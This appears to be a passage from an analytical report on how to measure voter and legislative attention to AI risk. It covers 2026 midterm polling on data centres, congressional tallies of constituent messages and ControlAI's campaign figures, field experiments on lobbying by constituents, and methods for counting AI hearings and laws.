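| What the poll measured | Pollster | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI drove their vote | Cygnal | 1% |
| Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot | 3% |
| AI data centres were "crucial" | AP Voter Poll | about 25% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | NBC News | 56% |
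| They opposed a data centre in their community | NBC News, CBS News | 76% |

The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so sampling error can't explain the gap between 25% and 1%. The 56% in NBC's exit poll looks less impressive next to the 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living.

TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, the 24-point gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.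 OpenAI paid for the poll and has an interest in data centres looking unimportant, but random assignment still makes the comparison between the halves credible. The finding that 3% put data centres first also matches a separate NBC poll from October.

Wlezien's model of how people judge politicians explains how a landslide and a score of 1% can both be right. Leaving aside everything except issues, a voter prefers candidate A to candidate B when

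$$\sum_j b_{ij}\,d_{ij}>0,\qquad d_{ij}=|S_{ij}-Q_{Bj}|^x-|S_{ij}-Q_{Aj}|^x$$

The weights $b_{ij}$ and the voter's positions $S_{ij}$ are the same as before, and $Q_{Aj}$ and $Q_{Bj}$ are the candidates' positions, so $d_{ij}$ is positive when A is closer to the voter. A ballot measure involves only one issue, so a voter would vote the same way whether they gave data centres a weight of 0.01 or 0.9. In a candidate race, an issue with a weight of 0.01 will almost never change the choice. Ballot measures therefore show which policy people want much better than they show salience.

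Under the model, Cygnal's 1% could also understate salience. If both candidates oppose data centres, $d_{ij}$ is zero and the issue can't affect the vote, however much the voter cares. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes a similar argument. Democrats who put data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and the article suggests that opposing data centres no longer set a Democrat apart because Republicans had turned against them too. Texas fits this to some extent. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had campaigned for a moratorium, but Abbott himself had told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data-centre permits, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to try the message, which would also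 explain their worse results.

Victories by candidates who attacked data centres are weak evidence in the other direction. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after running an advert that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", but Democrats won in so many places that the advert may have made no difference. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

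The best evidence that data centres changed votes for officials comes from Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre. Stanciuc reports that residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. This is good evidence that the issue was salient in Piqua, because a recall is much closer to a single-issue vote than a Senate race is, but Piqua may be unusual.

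### What voters were objecting to

The evidence is strongest for local costs. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). University of Massachusetts survey researchers let people explain their opposition in their own words, and in the results published in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. The article also lists a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage among the measures voters approved, though support for that ban presumably did not come from worry about superintelligence.

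Opposition to data centres also depends on how close they are. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. If fear of AI were the main cause, opposition should depend much less on location, since an AI system trained in Texas is as dangerous to someone in New Jersey as one trained nearby. Some people want AI development to continue as long as it happens somewhere else. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home.

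Distrust of technology companies and of the officials who deal with them probably added to the opposition. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the *Newsweek* webinar, connected the opposition to a long-standing distrust of large technology companies, particularly social media platforms. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Tax breaks also caused resentment. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organiser who said that the people closing schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. In TrueDot's poll, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who said the facilities themselves had.

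A wider fear of AI is harder to rule out, because people may not mention it when a pollster asks about a building. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing. Young union members in Michigan told him they were afraid for their careers. Persily also thought that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the facilities. These impressions come from people who talked to many voters, so they are worth testing, but they don't show how common the feeling was. Only one of these figures measures it directly, the 15% in TrueDot's survey who named AI harms. Those harms could include job losses and surveillance, so catastrophic AI risk was probably the main worry for fewer than 15%.

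A voter can have all these reasons at once. Someone who already distrusts AI companies may vote no over a small rise in their electricity bill that they would have accepted if a hospital had caused it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could use precinct results to test how much local effects matter to voters. If noise and land use matter most, opposition should be strongest near the proposed site and fall quickly with distance. If bills matter most, opposition should follow the boundaries of the electricity company's service area, even in places too far away to see or hear the building. If a general fear of AI matters most, opposition should vary less with distance and service area. However, precinct results don't show how individuals voted, so a precinct with many programmers might vote no because of its other residents.

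Precinct results also give a rough indication of salience. If 10,000 people vote for governor and 9,000 of them vote on the data-centre measure, 10% skipped it. If far more people skip a school levy on the same ballot, the data-centre measure probably mattered more to voters. Researchers need to check where each measure appears on the ballot, since people tend to skip the ones near the end.

Votes on other large buildings would help to separate objections to AI from ordinary objections to development. The best comparison for a data center is a warehouse or power plant in the same county with similar demands on land, water and electricity. If voters reject that project by the same margin, AI had little to do with their vote against the data center.

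A survey experiment could control the comparison more closely. Researchers would describe the same building to everyone but randomly vary whether it trains AI or streams films, and whether the developer guarantees that local bills won't rise. If the guarantee cuts opposition by 20 points and the mention of AI adds 3, bills are the better explanation. Detecting a drop from 76% to 71% would take about 1,200 people per version, by the same formula as for the Gallup series. The survey should first ask people for their reasons in their own words, and researchers should code bills, jobs, distrust of companies and catastrophic AI risk separately.

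To find out whether the issue changes votes for candidates, researchers would need to interview the same people several times, starting before campaign advertising begins. They could then compare people who had the same party, opinion of the president and worries about prices but different views on data centres. If opponents of data centres were more likely than the others to switch to a candidate who shared their view, the issue probably changed votes, regardless of what people told exit pollsters.

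## Counting what constituents tell legislators

People can call or write to Congress in any week, whereas a town votes on a data centre only once. Legislators and their staff also see these messages directly, but they rarely see search data or book sales. A weekly count of the people who raised AI risk with each office would therefore be very useful. Congressional offices keep such counts but rarely publish them, and most of the published figures come from the campaigns that asked people to write.

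### From a phone call to the mail report

Suppose a woman in Ohio worries about companies losing control of their AI systems and visits 5 Calls, a website that provides phone numbers and scripts for calling legislators. Its *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* provides a script in favour of H.R. 9917, a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to be able to slow down or shut off their models. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to ban superintelligence, contributed the text. Offices handle calls differently, but these are the usual steps.

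1. A junior staff member or intern answers, or the call goes to voicemail. In a surge, some calls get no answer at all, as Government Technology's *When You Call Your Congressperson Do They Listen* describes happening after the 2016 election. A tally of calls therefore stops rising once the phone lines are full, however many more people are trying to get through.

2. The staff member checks her address, because offices mainly want to hear from their own district or state. 5 Calls tells people who leave a voicemail to give their full street address so that the office will tally the call.

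3. The staff member enters the call in a database. Abernathy, who describes the results in *Managing constituent correspondence*, surveyed and interviewed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Software logged emails automatically, and 95% of offices recorded every letter and email. Staff had to enter calls by hand, and 79% of offices did so. Only 9% recorded Facebook messages.

4. The staff member tags the call by issue, which 89% of offices did. Fewer offices (65%) also noted which side the constituent was on. If the office has no tag for AI, the call might end up under "technology" or "jobs".

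5. Someone summarises the week's messages in a mail report. About a third of offices (34%) listed every issue, 49% listed only the top ones, and 17% listed none. Just nine offices gave the numbers for and against. Most sent the report to the chief of staff, but only about half sent it to the member of Congress.

The representative might therefore learn that AI came up that week but not what the callers wanted. If an office lists only its top five issues, AI could also drop out of the report because more people called about immigration, even if as many people called about AI as before. The "most important problem" (MIP) question has the same weakness. Abernathy's figures are more than a decade old, and offices may have automated more of the work since then.

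### Substitutes for the private tallies

The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, and the House treats a member's office records as the member's property. The messages also contain names, addresses and sometimes details of people's health or immigration status. Each office chooses its own categories (one representative told Abernathy "there are 435 different ways it's done"), so the tallies would be hard to add up even if every office published them.

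Researchers have four main substitutes, and each leaves out something important.

- Campaigns publish how many messages people sent through their tools. They rarely know how many of these an office recorded, and they choose when to announce a total.
- Call tools such as 5 Calls cover many issues at once. If a site shared its figures, an analyst could divide calls about AI by all calls made through the site that week, which would give an agenda share. People who use these sites are more politically active than most, though, and may lean towards one party.
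- Surveys can ask staff what they are hearing from constituents. Few staff respond, and their memories may favour whatever came up most recently.
- Records requests can reach some of the mail indirectly. A researcher can ask the Commerce Department for letters about AI that members of Congress forwarded to it, but these will be a small and unusual selection. Some states also open part of their legislators' or governor's mail to the public.

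A better measure would come from about 30 offices that agreed to share weekly counts by issue, without names. The group would have to include offices from both parties, all using the same definition of AI risk. Their counts would have a stable denominator, even though the offices would not represent all of Congress.

### The AI campaigns' own figures

By June 2026, ControlAI had counted more than 195,000 messages that people sent to elected officials with its help, urging them to support a ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI has an incentive to report a large number because it benefits from looking influential. However, the subject of the messages is unusually clear. ControlAI does not support data-centre moratoriums, for example, because they do not address extinction risk, so nearly all of the messages presumably concerned catastrophic AI risk rather than electricity bills.

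Congress has 535 voting members, so the total comes to about 365 messages per office. This assumes that every message went to a federal legislator, that all of them arrived, and that each office got the same number. The last assumption is wrong, because each voter has one representative but two senators. If every supporter wrote to all three, the average House office got about 150 messages and the average Senate office got 1,300. If supporters were also distributed like the general population, each senator from California got around 7,500 and each senator from Wyoming got a little over 100.

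These numbers are small for Congress. The average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020, or 1,250 a week. If ControlAI's supporters sent their messages over about a year, 150 messages would be roughly 0.2% of an office's annual email, and 365 would be less than 0.6%. But if all 150 arrived in the same week, they would equal 12% of a normal week's email, and AI could easily make that week's list of top issues.

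The messages came from a much smaller number of people. ControlAI's report on 2025 counted more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each. At that rate, around 37,000 people would have sent the 195,000 messages. Comparing ControlAI's total with another campaign's therefore requires knowing how many messages each supporter sent.

ControlAI's British campaign gives a rough idea of what such emails achieve. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, reports that British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails and that these had led an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Almost half of the parliamentarians who met ControlAI's staff signed, though those who agreed to a meeting were probably more sympathetic to begin with. The post's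 writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

The other large American figure comes from a petition against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) reported that more than 60,000 people had signed the petition. This number also comes from an interested party, since Common Sense Media ran the petition with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups that wanted the Senate to remove the ban. The announcement focused on sexual images, AI companions and children's data, so the signatures are reasonable evidence of worry about AI risk in general but weak evidence of worry about catastrophic AI risk.

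Adding the two totals would be a mistake because signing a petition is different from writing to a particular legislator, and some people may have done both.

### Separating organised from spontaneous contact

Both totals count messages that a campaign prompted, often with supplied text. An analyst needs to count spontaneous messages separately to learn how many people would have raised AI risk without being asked.

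The analyst first groups messages that share most of their wording. The analyst then compares the dates of the remaining messages with the dates when campaigns emailed their supporters, since people can respond to a campaign in their own words. Suppose an office gets 60 messages about AI in a week, of which 45 share the same text, 6 are calls that follow the same script, and 9 are in people's own words. If 4 of those 9 were sent on the day a campaign emailed its supporters, between 5 and 9 messages were spontaneous. The analyst should report that range, along with the 51 messages that clearly came from a campaign.

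Congressional staff make a similar distinction. The Congressional Management Foundation is a non-profit that advises congressional offices and trains people to lobby them. Its *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) draws on nine surveys of congressional staff between 2004 and 2015, with nearly 1,200 responses. In 2015, 94% of surveyed staff thought that visits from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker, and 92% thought the same of individualised emails, according to the foundation's press release.

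Form messages did much worse. Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* describes an early survey in which 44% of staff said individualised letters would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, compared with 3% for identical form letters. Half of the staff believed that campaigns sent identical messages without the constituent's knowledge or consent. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* cites another of the foundation's surveys, in which 70% of staff said fewer than 50 personalised emails would be enough to make an office consider a request, but only 16% said so of form emails. By that standard, the 150 messages that an average House office may have received from ControlAI's supporters could matter quite a lot if people wrote their own, but very little if they used a template.

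These surveys probably overstate how much constituents influence Congress. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters, and a trade group for associations and a company called Broadnet sponsored the 2017 report. In contrast, LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* surveyed staff in 26 offices and found that messages rarely influenced policy. Staff mainly replied to the messages and used them to follow rough sentiment. Junior staff often considered them misinformed or too late to be useful.

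Part of the disagreement arises because the foundation asked about an undecided lawmaker, and on many bills few lawmakers are undecided. Its finding that personal messages have more influence than form messages is more reliable than its percentages, because respondents who wanted to appear responsive would overstate the influence of both.

An experiment with senior aides supports that ranking. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 aides from 91 congressional offices in August 2016. One part of the survey asked aides to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters, how similar they were and who had written them. Aides rated how likely they were to mention the letters to their boss on a four-point scale, and their ratings were 0.92 points higher for 20 letters than for 2. Going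 from 20 letters to 200 added only 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant at the conventional level. Similar wording lowered the rating by 0.49 points. A tenfold increase in messages may therefore have much less than a tenfold effect, which is another reason not to treat a campaign's message total as a measure of its influence.

### Who contacts Congress

Even a perfect count of spontaneous messages would describe only the people who contact legislators, who are an unusual part of the public. The political scientist Michael Neblo testified to Congress in December 2025 about a survey of 1,001 American adults. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) reports that 22% of respondents said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. People tend to exaggerate how politically active they are, so Neblo puts the true figure at about one in seven, which is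 still more than 30 million people. If about 37,000 people sent ControlAI's messages, they were roughly one in a thousand of those who contacted Congress about anything in a year.

People with college degrees were more likely to report making contact. Among people who had not contacted a member of Congress, more than 40% believed that members did not care about their concerns, and more than 47% found contacting an office too difficult or time-consuming. Neblo concludes that silence often means frustration, not satisfaction. A small number of messages about AI risk from a district is therefore poor evidence that its residents are unconcerned, since they may be busy or have given up on Congress.

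Comparing AI with other issues partly corrects for concerned people who don't write to legislators. Someone who thinks that Congress ignores people like them will probably not write about AI or inflation, which lowers the counts for both. But the people worried about one issue may be more educated than those worried about another, or have a better campaign to help them write. Comparing an issue's share of messages to the same offices over time avoids some of these differences, provided the people who write stay roughly the same.

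### When AI writes the messages

Staff give personal messages more weight largely because such messages take effort to write. A chatbot can now write a distinct letter in seconds that tells a story about the sender's children and names a local factory. A campaign could build a chatbot into its "send" button and give every supporter different text. An office that detects campaigns by looking for repeated wording would then mistake organised messages for spontaneous ones.

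Sending messages had already become cheaper before chatbots. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a 2017 article, argued that producing 10,000 emails cost about as much as producing 100. Message volume had therefore become a poor sign of how much constituents cared. Personal wording was still a useful sign then because writing a letter took a person several minutes, but AI removes most of that work.

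Legislators don't seem good at telling AI-written emails from human-written ones. In an experiment reported in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than those of 2026, wrote the others. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails.

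An AI-written message can still express a real person's view, as when someone who struggles with English asks a chatbot to explain their worry to a senator. Messages sent in people's names without their consent are a bigger threat to the measure. This happened on a large scale before modern chatbots. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced millions of fake public comments on internet rules, along with about half a million fake letters to Congress. Many used the names and addresses of real people, so an address check would not have caught them.

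Analysts can reduce the problem by counting people instead of messages and contacting a random sample of the senders. If 180 of 200 people remember sending a message and agree with it, about 90% of the messages are genuine, give or take 4 points. Repeating the check every year would show whether that share was falling. Staff visits and town-hall questions are harder to fake than email, but far fewer people take part.

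AI could also improve the tallies. Neblo told Congress that software can find trends across thousands of messages, but warned that it could give too much weight to "the loudest or most automated voices". An office that now files a letter about losing control of AI under "technology" could use a language model to tag it more precisely. But if offices adopted such software at different times, the number of messages tagged as AI risk would jump even if constituents were writing about the same things as before.

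### Experiments on constituent contact

Legislators who hear from many constituents about a bill may vote for it because they already supported it or because voters in their district do, rather than because of the messages. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive messages.

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan tested the effect of emailing New Hampshire legislators about smoke-free workplace bills. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* estimates that the emails raised legislators' support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. The average legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing your representatives*, a later review of the evidence.

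Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, in a study published in 2015 that Bergan (2015) describes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*. They worked with a coalition that wanted the state to pass an anti-bullying law in 2011, and randomly assigned state legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. Those who agreed went straight through to the legislator's office. Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not have a larger effect, and the effect did not differ detectably by party, gender or how competitive the district was.

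Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested whether information about public opinion could change legislators' votes without constituents contacting them. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008 and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

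The true effect may have been larger, because legislators who received the results could have told colleagues in the comparison group. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2015) reanalysed the experiment to allow for this and estimated a total effect twice as large. That estimate is tentative because it depends on an assumption about which legislators shared information.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no effects of lobbying in four field experiments in two state legislatures. The experiments tested lobbyists rather than constituents, so they do not contradict Bergan's results, but they are a reason to be cautious about two positive studies of constituent contact.

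The results probably overstate what the same number of messages would do in Congress. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represented about 3,300 people at the time, while a member of the US House now represents about 760,000. If the effect depends on the share of constituents who contact their legislator, three emails in New Hampshire correspond to about 700 in a congressional district, and 22 calls to a member of Michigan's lower house correspond to about 190. A handful might be enough in Congress too if the effect depends on the absolute number, but this seems unlikely because congressional offices hear from so many people.

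Bergan notes that the Michigan bill had received little news coverage and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it. He expects smaller effects on well-known, polarising issues. An obscure AI bill with supporters in both parties might resemble the Michigan bill, but one that party leaders or large donors cared about would not. These experiments also measured only votes on bills that had already reached the floor. The more relevant question for most AI legislation, which none of them tested, is whether messages make a legislator pay more attention to an issue, by asking for a hearing or introducing a bill.

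### What staff believe about voters

Butler and Nickerson's result suggests that legislators often do not know what their constituents want, and the same seems to be true of congressional aides. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked senior aides to estimate what percentage of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates of local opinion from large surveys.

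Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across constituencies, but 91% of aides underestimated it in their own constituency. Similarly, 78% of aides underestimated support for limiting carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Only 9.6% of the staff invited to the survey responded, but differences in who chose to take part are unlikely to fully explain errors this common.

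Aides misjudged public opinion by more when their own opinions differed from their constituents' and when they had more contact with business and conservative groups. In the experiment with imagined letters, aides considered letters from a business's employees more representative of the constituency than letters from ordinary constituents. AI companies have many employees and lobbyists, so aides could misjudge opinion on AI in the same way, but no comparable survey has tested this.

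These errors concern which policies people support, and staff could be wrong about that but still have a good sense of salience. In the April 2026 survey by Punchbowl News, 6% of senior staff expected AI or data centres to be a top-three midterm issue, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The AI figure was similar for Democratic staff (7%) and Republican staff (5%).

This 6% measures something different from the 6% of voters in The Argument's poll who put AI in their own top two issues. If every aide had correctly believed that 6% of voters ranked AI near the top, none should have put it in the national top three. The staff survey therefore shows only that few aides expected AI to be one of the biggest election issues. The exit polls seven months later were consistent with that expectation, since far more voters chose the cost of living and corruption than AI.

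The survey also does not measure how much staff hear about AI from constituents. An office might get 200 messages about AI in a week, and its staff might still expect voters to choose a candidate based on grocery prices. A survey could measure these two things separately by asking the same aides how many messages about AI their office got last month and where they would rank AI among voters' priorities.

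### The vote on the state-law moratorium

In May 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. More than 60,000 people signed the petition against the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Public pressure may have contributed to the vote, but this sequence of events alone doesn't show that it did.

The vote cannot show this, partly because almost every senator voted for removal, regardless of how many constituents they had heard from. Researchers therefore cannot use it to check whether senators who heard from more constituents were more likely to vote that way. A vote for removal also did not necessarily mean that a senator opposed the ban. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

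Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who negotiated the compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it, had her own reason to oppose the ban, because her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. These opponents could have persuaded senators without the signatures, and news about the dispute could have caused both the signatures and the senators' opposition.

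Even a large effect from the petition would not have changed the outcome of the vote. If the petition influenced every senator as much as phone calls influenced Michigan's legislators, it added 12 percentage points to each senator's chance of voting for removal. Without the petition, removal would have lost about 12 votes and still passed by roughly 87 to 13.

If the petition mattered, it probably mattered earlier, when senators were deciding whether to accept a compromise. Researchers could test this by recording what each senator said about the ban between the House vote in May and the end of June, then checking whether senators moved against it soon after messages from their states increased. They would also need to account for when governors and attorneys general spoke out. The test would require a dated count of messages to each senator, which the public petition total does not provide.

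## Counting legislative attention to AI risk

A researcher with a dated count of messages to every senator would still need to decide which kind of legislative attention the messages might predict. Such attention ranges from speeches to laws, and these do not always rise and fall together. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI fell from 131 in 2023 to 102 in 2025. States passed a record 150 AI laws in 2025. Legislators' interest could therefore appear to be falling or rising, depending on which measure the researcher chose.

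Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the outcome before they test any predictor. Suppose they have five indicators (surveys, news, searches, costly acts such as purchases and votes, and messages) and seven kinds of legislative act, which makes 35 pairs to test. If no indicator predicted anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

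$$1-0.95^{35}\approx 0.83$$

Real tests are correlated because the same event can prompt both speeches and hearings, so the chance would be lower than 83%, but still high enough to make the best of 35 results weak evidence. Researchers should write down in advance which activity they will count, in which legislature, over what period, and how they define AI risk.

### From speeches to laws

The acts below run roughly from the cheapest to the most costly.

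| Act | What it shows | What inflates the count |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or post | A member wants the public to link them with the issue | It takes minutes, and members of Congress can add undelivered speeches to the official record |
| Letter | Several members agree on a request | Staff write it, and signing takes almost no effort |
| Written question | A member wants an official answer | In parliaments such as Britain's, members can submit many at once |
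| Bill introduced | A member will put a policy in writing | House and Senate copies, and reintroductions |
| Hearing | A committee chair gives the issue scarce time | Broad titles that bring in unrelated subjects |
| Committee vote | A majority of the committee will go on record | Batches of minor bills |
| Law | Both chambers and usually the president agree | Minor AI provisions in laws about something else |

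In September 2026, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, asked in a post titled *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Less than three months later, he introduced a major AI bill. But many similar posts lead to nothing, so his case is a poor basis for judging the value of such statements.

Three days after the post, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for urgent action on AI. They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Both numbers can be right, since the letter was not limited to the summer.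 The count also depends on the definition of an AI bill. On the day of the letter, the House passed a bill about who pays for data centres' electricity, which only some analysts would count.

Introduced bills are especially easy to overcount. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, listed 27 measures under civil liberties and consumer protection in August 2026, none of which concerned catastrophic AI risk. Twelve of the measures had versions in both chambers, so the 27 measures had 39 bill numbers. Four of those numbers belonged to the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, because its sponsors introduced it in both chambers in 2025 and again in 2026. One of the 27 measures had become law, one had passed the Senate, and the other 25 had only been introduced.

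Hearings are harder to multiply because committees have limited time, but their subjects are often unclear. In April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes members raising deepfake pornography, energy use, military AI and the possibility that people were "engineering our own destruction". Members clearly discussed catastrophic AI risk, but a count of formal hearings might omit the event because it was a roundtable. A count is also likely to include sessions that were mainly about other subjects. In early December, both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about AI chips diverted to China, and a search for AI hearings would probably find those sessions even though they were mainly about export controls.

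For most studies, the share of hearings that discuss AI risk is the best measure of attention, and committee votes are the best measure of early action. Hearings and committee votes take more effort than statements and happen more often than the passage of laws. But the majority party controls the committees, so a change of party control can alter both measures even if members' interest in AI stays the same.

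### One topic for each item

The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* is a standard system for sorting legislative activity. It has 21 major topics, such as health and macroeconomics, which are divided into 220 subtopics. *Multiclass Classification of Policy Documents with Large Language Models* (2023) describes one of the project's datasets, which covers 102,151 congressional hearings between 1946 and 2020.

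Coders classify each item by its main policy area, even if it also concerns a particular group or uses a particular tool. For example, the Policy Agendas Project's *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics*, from the American part of the network, puts mental health programmes for returning veterans under mental illness, not veterans' affairs. It puts a change to the tax deduction for home mortgages under consumer mortgages, not the tax code.

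This works well for agenda shares because each item counts once and the shares add up to 100%. It works badly for AI, which is often a tool used within a policy area rather than a policy area itself. Under these rules, a hearing on AI and layoffs would probably go under labour, one on autonomous weapons under defence, and one on losing control of AI most likely under technology. The total for technology would therefore miss many AI hearings and include many that had nothing to do with AI.

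Some bills have no obvious main topic. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Steptoe lists, would stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws on safety reviews of AI products, workers' share of the economic gains, and the centres' effects on energy costs and the environment. Two careful coders could choose different topics for it. Bevan, who led the work to reconcile the national versions of the codebook, reports in *Gone Fishing* that even the original codebook changed as national teams adapted it to their own countries.

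The simplest solution is to keep each item's single topic and add two yes-or-no labels, one for AI risk and one for catastrophic AI risk. An item can then stay under defence and still count towards AI. The Comparative Agendas Project advises people who track one issue to check the text summaries as well as the codes.

A language model could apply the labels cheaply, but its error rate may vary a lot by topic. In one test from *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), GPT-4o sorted congressional bills by topic, and its F1 scores for 20 of the 22 categories ranged from 0.54 to 0.86. As with news stories, people need to code a sample by hand to check how far off the totals are.

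### Calculating an agenda share

The denominator of AI's share of the hearing agenda is the total number of hearings the legislature held that year. In this invented example, the second year is an election year, so members spend more time campaigning and hold fewer hearings.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hearings | 2,000 | 1,250 | 100% | 100% |
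| About AI, under any topic | 50 | 40 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| About AI, filed under technology | 20 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Discuss catastrophic AI risk | 4 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The number of AI hearings fell by 20%, but AI's agenda share rose by 28%. Counting only the hearings filed under technology would instead show the share falling by 20%, because more of the AI hearings in the second year were filed under other topics. The share for catastrophic AI risk doubled, but only because there was one more hearing on it and fewer hearings overall. Reporting the counts next to the shares makes the reason for the doubling obvious.

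For a yearly record of Congress whose volumes vary in size, the Policy Agendas Project's *CQ Almanac Codebook* also recommends proportions over absolute counts.

### What the AI Index counts

Stanford HAI's totals are the most convenient public record of AI legislation. The number of state AI laws passed each year rose from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025, including 20 in California. At the federal level, the United States passed 25 AI laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 country. That averages 2.5 a year, which is too few to test whether a monthly indicator predicts new laws.

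The state figure includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it misses laws that use other terms, such as "automated decision system". It can also include laws in which AI is a minor detail. In the international comparison, a large law with several AI provisions counts once. Stanford HAI warns that the volume of legislation does not measure its significance.

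Few of these laws concern catastrophic AI risk. The report describes state laws on mental health chatbots, AI companions, discrimination and labels for AI-generated media. Its example of a 2025 US federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The clearest exception is California's SB 53, which requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Even if three other state laws in 2025 had been similar, together they would have made up less than 3% of the total. In 2026, Illinois also passed a safety bill for the most advanced models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

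The total also includes both laws that regulate AI and laws that limit its regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act limits how far the government can restrict AI, though it requires risk management when AI controls critical infrastructure. The act is evidence that Montana's legislators paid attention to AI, but a count that includes both it and SB 53 does not measure support for regulation.

The hearings data have a different problem because they count witnesses rather than hearings, so a hearing with eight witnesses counts four times as much as one with two. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then jumped to 131 in 2023. The figures also lack a denominator, such as all witnesses who appeared before Congress that year. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into 12 subject areas, led by general AI governance (113) and national security and defence (74), but has no separate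 area for catastrophic AI risk. The jump after 2022 is probably too large to be explained by changes in hearing size, but smaller movements, including the later fall to 102, are harder to interpret.

### Scoring every member of Congress

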